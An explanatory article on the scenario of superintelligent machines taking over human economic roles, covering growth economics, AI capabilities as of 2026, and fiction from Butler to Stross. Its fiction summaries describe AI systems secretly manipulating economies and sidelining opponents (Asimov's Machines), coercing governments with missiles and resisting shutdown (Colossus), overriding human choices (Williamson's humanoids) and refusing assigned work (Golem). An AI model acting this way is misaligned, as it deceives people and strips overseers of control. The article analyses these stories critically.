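# Superintelligent computers and the end of human economic roles: the scenario, its economics and its origins in science fiction

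## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

The takeover of human economic roles by superintelligent computers is a scenario, a possible future worked out in detail without the claim that it will happen. Computer systems come to surpass people in all intellectual work, do the jobs that people now do for pay, and change how fast economies grow. Fiction writers developed the idea first, and the mathematicians I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge helped bring it into science. The economist William Nordhaus called one version the "economic singularity", a point after which advances in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

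Economists now take the subject seriously. In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organization, held a conference on it at Stanford. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, recounts that the organizers asked participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that AI at or beyond the human level exists, and think through what that would mean for their own fields. Much of the economic literature likewise examines what would happen if such machines existed, and mostly leaves it to others to estimate how likely they are.

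### Four claims

It is easier to judge the scenario as four claims than as one prediction:

1. Machines surpass people in intellectual work.
2. Machines improve themselves, by designing better machines that design better ones still.
3. Machines take over the roles for which people now earn money.
4. Growth and society change sharply as a result.

A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is rapid self-improvement in which each improvement helps produce the next. A superintelligence could exist without an intelligence explosion, though people often confuse the two. If a company owned a machine better than every human researcher, building its successor might still require experiments that take months and chip factories that take years to build, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. *Economic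 Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, concludes that automating research alone may accelerate growth if many machines can usefully work in parallel, but may leave growth bounded if basic constraints on research persist.

Self-improvement does not put anyone out of work by itself either. Software could get better at designing software while robots remained clumsy and the law still required a human signature. Customers may also want a person to do the work. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services as areas where demand for humans might survive full automation. A machine that can do a job for $200 an hour also does not displace someone who does it for $30. Trammell and Korinek expect such machines to displace workers eventually, because a machine whose cost stays the same becomes profitable once wages have risen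 far enough.

Replacement without a jump in growth has a partial precedent. Tractors and harvesters took over most farm work in the rich countries, and output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. But the farm workers found other jobs, and there would be none to find if machines took them all. Even if machines did take every job, they would add little to output at first if they cost only slightly less than the people they replaced. They would move income from workers to owners, so society could change a good deal before growth did. Replacement without faster growth would probably be hard to sustain, though. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, growth speeds up under almost any standard assumptions, as Trammell and Korinek show, unless some other input such as land or energy runs short.

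### Matching people and surpassing them

A machine matches people if it performs intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that does at least this well on every such task. Superintelligence requires much greater ability, and many economic models do not depend on it.

Machines only as capable as people could transform the economy, because they can be copied. Raising and training a doctor takes more than two decades. If a machine did the job as well as an average doctor, its owner could add a second one, or a millionth, for the price of the hardware and electricity. People are the scarce input in an economy because their number grows slowly, while machines can be added quickly. Machines that match people would remove that scarcity, and some of them could make more machines. Trammell and Korinek accordingly define "transformative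 AI" without mentioning intelligence, as AI that makes machines a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on their own.

Agrawal and colleagues summarize a conference paper in which the economist Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption would hold back innovation however clever the machines became. In his analysis, AI that covers a broad range of research tasks does more for innovation than AI that is superhuman at a narrow set of them.

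Surpassing people matters more for other questions, such as whether machines could make discoveries that no number of human researchers would reach, or whether people could still supervise them. The distinction between matching and surpassing people also blurs when systems are fast and numerous. The conference organizers borrowed the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and took it to mean millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest people, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Even if each system were only as capable as an average office worker, together they would still do things that no human organization can.

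### A bakery with workers and machines

A bakery can illustrate the few economic terms needed here. Its inputs include labor, which is the hours its staff work, and capital, which is its ovens and mixers, along with any robots and software. Suppose that after the bakery pays for flour and power, $60 of every $100 left goes to the staff and $40 to the owners of the equipment. The bakery's labor share is then 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. Economists calculate the same fractions of national income for whole countries.

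If the price of machines halves while wages stay the same, the bakery's response depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is roughly the percentage by which a firm increases its machines per worker when machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers.

If σ is 2, the bakery has four times as many machines per worker. Each machine costs half as much, so the machine bill per worker doubles and the labor share falls from 60 to 43 percent. If σ is 0.5, the bakery has only about 1.4 times as many machines per worker, because a second mixer is not much use without somebody to tend it. The machine bill per worker then shrinks, and the labor share rises to 68 percent. If σ is exactly 1, the lower price and the additional machines cancel out, and the labor share stays at 60 percent.

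Economists call inputs gross substitutes when σ is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1. Trammell and Korinek place σ at or below 1 in present-day economies, so the scarcity of workers limits what extra machines can add. If AI pushed σ above 1 and kept it there, machines alone could drive growth, and the labor share would fall toward zero.

Workers can earn more even as their share of income falls. If the bakery's income tripled to $300 with the same staff, a labor share of 43 percent would come to $129, more than twice the original $60. But wages can also fall, and Trammell and Korinek regard their direction as deeply uncertain.

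Productivity is output per unit of input. In a bakery, labor productivity is the number of loaves produced per hour of work, and a second oven raises it. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth in output that more labor or capital does not explain. If the owner rearranges the night shift and gets 5 percent more bread from the same people and ovens, total factor productivity has risen by 5 percent. Robots are capital, so adding many of them could raise output a lot and leave total factor productivity nearly flat.

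A job is a coarse unit for analysing automation because it combines many tasks. A baker, for example, mixes dough, watches the oven, ices cakes, orders flour and deals with customers. In a task-based model, economists treat production as many such tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and automation proceeds task by task. Suppose that icing takes half the staff's time and that machines come to do everything else instantly. The same staff can then make at most twice as many cakes. Icing is the weak link, or bottleneck, which is the task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Economists disagree about whether to expect explosive growth, meaning output growth many times the historical rate, largely because they disagree about how many weak links there are and how long they last.

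If machines learn to ice cakes too, the staff must find other work or face technological unemployment, which is lasting joblessness caused by machines taking over work. Many works of fiction end more happily in post-scarcity, where bread and everything else is so plentiful that nobody needs to pay for it.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, now finish software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this ability by a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models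 can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. AI has also proved major open conjectures. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (Euronews, 2026) credited the result to AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI had already proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and human experts have unpacked that proof, according to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

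Machines already surpass people in parts of intellectual work, but surpassing them in "practically every field" is still hypothetical. Machines fall short most clearly on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gap is narrowing. A year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has since reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal.

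Self-improvement exists so far only in a partial form. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI already speeds up AI research at one company. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an automated "research intern" in September. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports uneven performance, with OpenAI's agents finishing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. An intelligence explosion in which machines choose the research as well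 as do it has not happened.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against drawing conclusions about jobs from a time horizon of about a work week. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and an experienced employee would often be quicker. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and can't be scored automatically. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real ones and 41 times Google's. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed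 METR's data and found the step from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

General replacement of paid workers is therefore still hypothetical, and so is explosive growth.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Stories and novels are good evidence of what people had imagined by a certain date, and sometimes of which objections they had already noticed, but they are very poor evidence of what machines will do. Papers, letters and citations can establish how the idea spread from fiction into science and economics, but that history doesn't settle whether the idea is true.

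Economists can use a model to work out what follows from given assumptions, for instance that the labor share falls toward zero if σ stays above 1 and machines keep accumulating. They can't use it to determine whether σ will stay above 1. They can calculate a growth rate by putting measured or guessed numbers into the equations, but that rate is only about as reliable as the least reliable of those numbers.

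Growth and employment statistics are the only direct evidence of what AI has done to economies so far. They are published late, and AI's effects on them are hard to separate from those of other causes. They can refute the claim that mass replacement of workers has already happened, but steady growth up to now cannot rule out the scenario, which describes a later break with past trends.

Surveys show what economists, AI researchers, forecasters and the public expect, and how much they disagree. The weight their expectations deserve depends partly on how accurate their earlier forecasts were. Surveys can also show whether people who read or watch more science fiction have different expectations, but these people differ from others in many ways, so the fiction may not be the cause. To test whether fiction changes people's minds, researchers have to assign stories at random and compare people's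 answers afterwards, and even these experiments usually measure only short-term effects.

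## Fiction about machines that do all the work

Writers had imagined much of the takeover of human jobs by machines before anyone built an electronic computer. Samuel Butler began in 1863 with a letter to a newspaper. By 1954 E. M. Forster, Karel Čapek, Jack Williamson, Kurt Vonnegut and Frederik Pohl had followed with a play, a novel and several stories.

These stories lead to three outcomes: people sink into idle dependence on the machines, most people become a surplus class with enough to live on but no role, or there is a revolt, by displaced workers or by the machines. Few of the machines are superintelligent, but they are cheap and tireless, and they do ordinary jobs well enough that nobody hires a person.

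### Butler's machine attendants

*Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler, an English writer, spent four years in New Zealand and got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863 he applied Darwin's ideas to machines in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He described machines as a new kingdom of life, bred by people and developing much faster than animals or plants. He expected them to acquire a power of self-regulation that would do for them what intellect has done for people, and he predicted that humanity would eventually become "the inferior race".

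Butler thought that machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors, and that more people were spending their lives on such work every day. Because the machines would depend on people, he reasoned, they would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and people would probably be better off than they were in 1863. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were slaves already. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of it. He left out unemployment, prices and wages, and did not ask who owned the machines.

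Butler said in the preface to the revised edition of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Erewhon is a remote country whose people once destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, after a scholar persuaded them that machines would come to rule them. The scholar makes an economic argument that the letter lacked. Anyone who doesn't use the best machines falls behind competitors, so each manufacturer has good reason to buy the next machine, even if all of them would prefer that machines stopped improving. Another Erewhonian writer replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man digging with a spade has lengthened his forearm. Butler based this reply on a second newspaper article.

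Adeline Knapp, an American journalist, introduced wages to this fiction with "The Discontented Machine" (1894), which Glenn (2022) excerpts in *Radium Age AI*. A machine in a shoe factory demands the same pay as the factory's "hands", who, as far as it can see, only wait on it. The owner responds with the standard threat against human strikers, that the market is full of others willing to take its place, in this case machines, and the machine loses the dispute.

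### The manager's promise in *R.U.R.*

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* premiered in Prague in January 1921 and introduced the word "robot". Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* derives the word from the Czech *robota*, the forced labor of serfs. The robots have bodies of artificial flesh. A company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes them on an island and sells them worldwide, so its shareholders own the factory and its customers own the robots. When a visitor, Helena Glory, comes to plead for the robots' freedom, the managers explain the business to her with a surprisingly complete economic argument.

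In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, a robot does the work of two and a half people. The company makes one for $120, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and its labor costs at most three quarters of a cent an hour, including food. Busman, the commercial director, says prices in general have fallen to a third of what they were. The company has half a million robots growing wheat in Argentina. A loaf of bread costs two cents in Europe, and he expects it to cost a tenth of a cent in five years. Factories that don't buy robots go bankrupt, and those that do fire their workers. The scholar in *Erewhon* worried about this kind of competition. S. Fowler Wright also used it in "Automata" (1929), in which the industrial worker has vanished "before the pressure of economic law", in a passage Glenn quotes.

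By Busman's figures, a robot costs three quarters of a cent an hour and replaces two and a half people, so a factory can buy the equivalent of an hour of human work for 0.3 cents. Since these robots are perfect substitutes for workers, no worker can charge more than that for long. At this wage, a worker would need nearly seven hours to earn a two-cent loaf. Once the loaf cost a tenth of a cent, it would take twenty minutes, unless robots had also become cheaper and lowered the wage. Whether workers end up richer or poorer depends on whether bread or robots get cheaper faster, which Busman doesn't consider.

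Alquist, the company's builder, objects that every worker in the world will be out of a job. Domin, the general manager, agrees, but says that within ten years robots will make so much that "nothing will cost anything". He predicts that everyone will take what they need, poverty will end, and people will do only what they want and spend their lives perfecting themselves. He admits that some terrible things may happen first.

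In the 1923 English version of *R.U.R.*, by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair, Domin says only that things will be "practically without price". People with no wage and no property still couldn't buy bread at any price above zero. Competition can push a price down to the cost of production, but that cost stays above zero because the robots eat, the wheat takes up land, and the company charges for every robot it sells. The goods would be free only if somebody gave them away, and Domin never explains who would do that or why the shareholders would let them.

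### The revolt and its causes

The next act takes place ten years to the day after Helena's visit, the deadline for Domin's promise. Much of it has come true. Alquist complains that nobody even has to reach out a hand for food any more. But the company still sells its robots for money, and Busman's books show 520 million in cash and cheques.

Workers rose up and smashed robots, and the robots were then armed and killed a great many people. Governments later bought robots as soldiers, and a newspaper reports that robot troops have massacred 700,000 people on a commander's orders. Domin calls all of this a transitional stage. The same newspaper reports another week without a single birth. Alquist blames idleness, and says that women will not bear children to men whom nobody needs. Dr. Gall, the head of research, also suspects that humanity has become superfluous, but he admits that he doesn't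 understand the cause. These explanations don't work as biology, and the lack of births is better read as an image of people who have lost their purpose. Gall explains more convincingly why nobody halts production. He says people would lynch anyone who tried, because robots make their lives so much easier.

Then the robots form a union in Le Havre. Their leaflets order robots everywhere to exterminate humanity, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and go back to work. Domin decides to build more robots, in a separate factory for each country and with different languages, so that they will hate each other and never unite again.

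While the robots surround the house, the managers argue about who is to blame. Gall confesses that he made a few hundred robots more irritable and more human, and Helena admits that she begged him to. Gall also blames the governments that taught robots to fight. Alquist blames science and technology, and says that humanity is dying for the sake of the shareholders' dividends. Busman calculates that Gall altered about one robot in a million, which he thinks is far too few to matter. He thinks the real cause is that the company made too many robots, because customers kept ordering them. He laughs at the idea that a managing director controls production, and says that supply and demand control it.

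Čapek does not settle the argument, but Busman's explanation is the most useful for thinking about economics because it doesn't depend on a villain or a technical fault. Each buyer acts sensibly, and together they produce a result that none of them wanted. Canavan (2015) makes a related point in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that the giant planning computers in Cold War science fiction stand for Soviet-style economies, but that a market is just as far beyond any one person's control.

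Busman dies trying to buy the robots off with the half billion. Years earlier, when Helena wanted wages for robots, the managers had explained why money wouldn't sway them. Robots take pleasure in nothing and so have nothing to spend it on. After the massacre the robots work longer hours and run out of room to store what they make, but they keep producing though no one is left to consume it.

The robots also can't make more of themselves, because Helena burned the only copies of the formula. They spared Alquist because he works with his hands, and they now order him, a builder, to rediscover it. Domin said in the opening scene that robots could recite a twenty-volume encyclopedia but never thought of anything new. They can run every factory on Earth but can't solve this research problem. *R.U.R.* depicts the complete replacement of labor without superintelligence, and its robots couldn't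 start an intelligence explosion because they can't copy themselves.

### Idle dependence

In Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground, each in a single room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, clothing, music and conversation at the press of a button. Nobody earns or pays for anything, and nobody owns the Machine in the ordinary sense, though a committee administers it. People spend their time giving and hearing lectures, mostly about other people's ideas, and their bodies have grown feeble.

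The Machine has a "mending apparatus" that repairs it, and when that apparatus falls into disrepair, the rest of the Machine fails too, as *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* recounts. By then nobody understands the whole system. People complain about each new fault, then get used to it, until the air and light fail. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but his worry is more practical than Butler's. He worries that people lose a skill once machines take it over, and that the loss seems harmless as long as the machines work.

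John W. Campbell, an American writer and editor, gave this plot a gentler ending in "The Machine" (1935). A thinking machine looks after all the needs of a humanlike race, who then become less intelligent and less able to cope. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the machine leaves the planet so that they can learn to live on their own again.

In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) the machines never break down. Sleek humanoid robots arrive in an American town and offer to do everything for everyone. They charge no wages, but their customers sign over their property. Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of household robot, soon loses his business. The humanoids have one rule, which is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They apply it so strictly that they stop people from driving, using tools or doing anything else that might hurt them. Underhill's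 daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as a humanoid. The humanoids give drugs or brain surgery to anyone who remains unhappy.

Ownership matters less here than in *R.U.R.*, because the owners lose as much as the workers do. Williamson's humanoids come closer to superintelligence than the other machines in this group, since they do nearly everything better than people. But the harm comes from their instructions, and a far less capable robot following the same instructions could make a person just as miserable if nobody could switch it off.

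Forster objects to dependence on machines because it is fragile, and Williamson because it is compulsory. It is less clear what is wrong with dependence when the machines are reliable and people are content, and the remaining disagreement is about what makes a life good. In "The Apple", a *Star Trek* episode from 1967, a computer called Vaal provides for a small society whose members never fall ill or grow old. Captain Kirk destroys it to set them free, over the objections of his officer Spock, who thinks that a society may choose a system that works for it. Canavan largely agrees with Spock, pointing out that the inhabitants did not feel oppressed and lack both the numbers and the knowledge to survive without Vaal.

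### A class without a role

Vonnegut worked in public relations at the manufacturer General Electric before he wrote *Player Piano* (1952), which has the most detailed economy of the group. Factories run on tape recordings of the movements of their best machinists. Private companies own the machines, a committee of industrialists coordinates the companies, and a computer called EPICAC decides how much of everything the country needs. The government taxes away the part of industry's income that used to go to wages and redistributes it. Most people therefore have a house full of appliances, although they earn almost none of the national income through useful work. Anyone who can't do a job better than a machine must join the army or a public works corps.

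A small class of engineers and managers, selected by tests, still has real jobs, but these can be automated too. When one engineer designs a device that does his job, the company promptly dismisses him and everyone else in his job category.

The problem in Vonnegut's society is that people feel useless. They still have an income, but it doesn't replace the role they lost. Domin overlooked the same problem when he assumed that people with nothing to do would perfect themselves. Vonnegut's displaced workers eventually revolt and smash machines of every kind, including some that they need. Before the rebellion is over, they are happily repairing a drinks machine. They evidently miss useful work, and they will probably rebuild the system that took it from them.

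Pohl satirized abundance in "The Midas Plague" (1954). Robots produce so much that people have a duty to use it up. The poor live in huge houses and struggle to get through their quotas of food, clothes and entertainment, while the rich enjoy the luxury of living simply and going to work. In effect, goods have a negative price, because the authorities punish people who don't consume enough. The hero, Morey Fry, secretly has his household robots wear out his clothes and use up his quota. He expects to go to prison, but the authorities are delighted and adopt his idea of using robots to consume the goods that robots make.

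The plot has an obvious hole if taken literally, since people could switch off some of the robots. Pohl was mocking a consumer society in which buying things had begun to seem like a civic duty. In an ordinary slump, goods go unsold because people can't afford them, whereas Pohl's characters can afford them but don't want any more. So the story is weak evidence that automation leads to overproduction. If most people lost their wages to automation and nobody redistributed the income, goods would be far more likely to go unsold because people lacked money.

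### Are the stories against machines?

Most of these works end badly, so they can easily be read as warnings against machinery. Jordan reads *R.U.R.* as "a critique of mechanization" and of how it can dehumanize people. The play gives some support for this reading, since Alquist prays for people to return to work. So does an interview Jordan quotes, in which Čapek remarked that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands.

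But Čapek also gave Domin a strong case. During the siege, Domin tells Alquist that forced work humiliates people and that he wanted nobody to grow stupid standing at somebody else's machines. He hates poverty, has no interest in dividends, and regrets nothing, even with the robots at the fence. Alquist had argued earlier that there was dignity in service and in getting tired after a day's labor, and Domin conceded that there may have been. Čapek later explained that he had meant to present several views of progress.

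He was more direct in an article for the *Daily Express*, which the *Dominion*'s "The Man and the Machine" (1929) quotes at length. He wrote that there is no conflict between people and machines if the machine is good and people handle it properly. He did not fear machines becoming masters and thought it worse "if we men are bad masters" of human affairs. An article written nine years later can't prove what he intended in 1920, but it fits the plot, in which people arm the robots, order the massacres and keep buying more robots.

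The other writers also let someone defend the machines. In *Player Piano* an official boasts to a foreign visitor that automation has greatly raised the average person's standard of living. The rebels concede in their manifesto that replacing people with machines is not necessarily bad, but they object to doing it without regard for what people want. In "With Folded Hands" the inventor built the humanoids after his earlier discoveries had led to a war that devastated his planet, and the humanoids do end war.

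Campbell went further in "The Last Evolution" (1932), which *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* summarizes. People and intelligent machines live together peacefully, with people contributing creativity and machines contributing logic. Humanity still dies out, but this time alien invaders kill it, even though the machines design ever more intelligent successors to try to save it.

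## Fiction about machines that outthink and govern people

The robots in *R.U.R.* do all the world's work but can't solve a research problem. Another line of stories begins with a mind far better than any human one. People in these stories lose their say over events, sometimes while keeping their jobs.

### Superhuman intelligence before computers

The first such mind in fiction probably belonged to a child, Victor Stott, in the English novelist J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911). Victor's father, a famous cricketer, wants a son without habits so that he can train him into an exceptional player. But Victor has an enormous head, a superhuman intellect and little interest in anyone around him.

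In an essay for Literary Hub, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asks why the idea of a superior mind that was not supernatural was new in 1911. Western thinkers since Plato had ranked plants, animals, humans, angels and God on a ladder, and believed that nothing could move up it. Most people later understood evolution as a climb, although Darwin did not describe it that way. Chiang thinks that only then could people imagine a being further along the same line as humans without making it supernatural. Intelligence also had to become measurable. Francis Galton timed people's reactions in the 1880s and 1890s to gauge their mental ability, and Alfred Binet introduced a test for children by 1905. Chiang's explanation is hard to test, but it fits the dates and accounts for why the superior mind was a product of heredity instead of engineering.

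Victor neither rules nor displaces anybody. A character named Lewes says that if such a child went on developing, "there would be no place for him in the world's economy". Lewes has just said that nature always maintains her average, so by "economy" he probably means the general order of things, not jobs and trade. Victor dies young. His patron, Henry Challis, is left fearing that perfect knowledge would remove every reason to act, because the pleasure lies in solving problems and solved problems are no longer interesting.

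The superhuman child in Olaf Stapledon's *Odd John* (1935) is more practical. As Chiang recounts, John interviews an industrialist and decides that getting rich is the best way to gain independence and power. He later founds a community with others like himself. The world's nations consider it a threat, and its members choose to die rather than fight them.

### Machines that plan production

In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four Machines with superhuman intelligence plan production, one for each Region of the Earth. Officials follow the Machines' advice because it is good. Ching Hso-lin, who looks after the economic welfare of half the world's people, admits that his job is largely "a sinecure". Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks the old quarrel over who should own the means of production has become pointless, since any sensible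 owner would do what the Machines advise.

Engineers built the Machines in ten steps. Mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain that could help with the calculations needed to design such brains, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on. This is a slow intelligence explosion with people involved at every step, and it ends in a machine that no human can check. But Asimov kept the Machines' superiority narrow. Byerley insists that they are not "super-brains" and surpass people only at collecting and analyzing data.

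The plot concerns small errors. World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in Tientsin has laid off workers. Byerley notices that several of the businessmen and engineers involved belong to the Society for Humanity, whose members resent taking orders from a Machine. He suspects them of disobeying in order to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the Society.

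Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behavior, tells him that disobedience can't work because each refusal becomes data for the next calculation. If a steel executive always makes 5 percent more than he is told to, the Machine can ask for about 5 percent less than it wants. So the errors must be deliberate. The Machines obey a law against harming people, which they have extended to humanity as a whole. They have concluded that humanity would suffer most from losing them, so they are quietly moving their opponents out of positions of influence. One member of the Society runs an iodine plant. A more efficient competitor opens in the same city, the Machine doesn't warn him, and his plant fails. He becomes an engineer in the new plant, with less pay and responsibility.

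A rereading in Deseret News (2026) finds it more alarming that the errors fall on particular people than that they waste resources. The victims also have no way to appeal. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the steel figures, it replies that "the matter admits of no explanation". Calvin concedes that her theory is a guess. Its serious weakness is that she could use it to explain any result, by taking good results as evidence of the Machines' competence and bad ones as evidence of a hidden purpose. A Machine that had broken down would look much the same as one with a hidden purpose.

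Calvin is nonetheless pleased. She says people were always at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, and the Machines now understand those forces. Canavan compares her attitude to the economist Friedrich Hayek's trust in markets, which combine more knowledge than any one person can hold. The comparison fits the loss of control but not the treatment of the iodine manufacturer, because a market can't decide to get rid of a man, even if it can ruin him.

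Asimov seems to have become less hopeful. Canavan describes Asimov's later stories about Multivac, a single computer in charge of the world's economy and military. In "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), Multivac secretly arranges its own destruction because it can no longer bear the human misery it has to process. In "The Machine That Won the War" (1961), people have fed it such unreliable data that a general makes his decisions by tossing a coin. An official in "The Evitable Conflict" had dismissed that danger, arguing that a Machine would reject any figure inconsistent with the rest of its data.

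In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, a computer coerces governments instead of persuading them. The United States hands its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a sealed computer, so that no human mistake can start a war. Colossus discovers a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and links up with it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers use their missiles to force them to restore it. The designers made Colossus impossible for an enemy to switch off, so the United States cannot switch it off either.

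In the 1970 film of the novel, Colossus promises an end to famine, overpopulation and disease, and tells people that all they will lose is "the emotion of pride". Calvin says the Machines keep their rule secret to avoid hurting human pride, so Asimov and Jones describe nearly the same bargain. In Jones's version people know about it, and Colossus kills those who refuse, while the rest live on as its well-supplied subjects. But a far less intelligent computer could have seized power with the same missiles, so *Colossus* is mainly a story about handing over weapons. Asimov's Machines have no weapons, and rule because people have stopped making economic decisions without them.

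### Minds that leave people behind

In *Golem XIV* (1973, expanded 1981), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem questioned an assumption that Asimov and Jones shared, that a greater mind would carry on with the task its builders gave it. The American military builds Golem to plan strategy, but Golem finds the subject uninteresting and refuses. Instead it lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about the accidental nature of human evolution and about minds greater than its own. People are only its audience, and it doesn't govern them or take their jobs. Eventually it falls silent, and nobody knows why.

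In Vernor Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981), hackers meet in a shared virtual world and hide their legal names, since anyone who learns a hacker's name can blackmail him. One of them, the Mailman, is taking over governments through their data systems. He always replies after a long delay because he is an abandoned government security program that runs too slowly to hold a conversation. Two hackers defeat the program by seizing so much of the world's computing power that their own minds briefly become superhuman. People keep a place in this future by merging with the machines. One of the two hackers, an old woman, is copying herself into the network as her body fails.

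In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a small group of people travel into the far future inside fields that stop time and emerge on an Earth that has been empty of people since the 23rd century. Some think that humanity turned into something greater, others that an enemy destroyed it, and Vinge leaves the question open. Technology was improving so fast before the disappearance that the last travelers to leave have far better machines than those who left a few decades earlier, which lets them dominate the group.

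### The Culture and its Minds

The Scottish writer Iain M. Banks imagined people living comfortably alongside machines far more intelligent than themselves. His series about the Culture, a spacefaring civilization, began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 (Strange Horizons, 2014). The Culture's most powerful members are the Minds, the artificial intelligences that run its starships and giant habitats. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, credits their work with making the Culture a post-scarcity society.

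In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks described an economy in which automated factories make everything. Their computers are too simple to be conscious, so using them exploits nobody. Human labor is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". Some production needs intelligent supervision, and the Culture adjusts how much is needed to suit the number of people and machines who want to do it. Banks thought that people hate to feel useless as well as exploited, so he gave the Culture a branch called Contact, which does good works among other civilizations and lets the citizens at home feel "vicariously useful".

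Vonnegut's displaced workers would probably find this a poor substitute, because a person who knows that a job exists mainly to keep people happy may not get much satisfaction from it. Unlike those workers, Banks's citizens have no engineers or managers looking down on them, since no human in the Culture has a necessary job.

It is hard to say who governs the Culture. Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, calls its social and political structure somewhat unclear. Any citizen can call a referendum, and each citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Machines then usually carry out the decision, while people take turns as liaison officers. Starships don't need a human crew, and Banks described the people aboard as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He added that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to their guests.

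Minds do sometimes harm people, although The New Atlantis maintains that they never do. In *Excession* (1996), one ship torments a man to death in his dreams for his part in a genocide, and a group of Minds conspires to provoke a war. Citizens have no way to stop a Mind except through other Minds.

The happy outcome therefore depends on what the Minds want. Other machines design them to enjoy existence and desire experience, and Banks thought it "quite possible" that real ones would agree to help the civilization that made them. He also argued, with only human tastes as a guide, that an intelligent machine would never fill the universe with copies of itself because it would find the idea boring. Lem's Golem also has a strong desire to understand things, and it loses interest in people.

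### An economy closed to humans

*Accelerando* (2005), by the British writer Charles Stross, opens with a cheerful picture of abundance. Manfred Macx gives his inventions away to people who will make fortunes from them and, according to the forum post *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, never has to pay for anything. Marszalski (2021), in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models*, connects him with "agalmics", the study of how to produce and share goods that aren't scarce. Manfred expects the problem of allocating resources to disappear within a decade.

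In Stross's *Accelerando*, a set of algorithms called Economics 2.0, which works without people, has made capitalism obsolete by the 2070s. Machines are taking apart Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon to turn them into computers. About eleven billion people are left, most of them near Earth.

In passages that Marszalski quotes, Manfred's grandson Sirhan explains why they can't join in. Some people first tried uploading, or running their minds as software. This let them copy themselves to get more done, but they still thought like humans and couldn't keep up. To take full advantage of Economics 2.0, a person needs extensions that replace the continuous stream of consciousness with a record of bids and requests between software agents. The result trades very efficiently but is no longer recognizably a person. Sirhan says "You can't retrain as a seagull", whereas displaced workers under capitalism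 could at least try to learn another trade.

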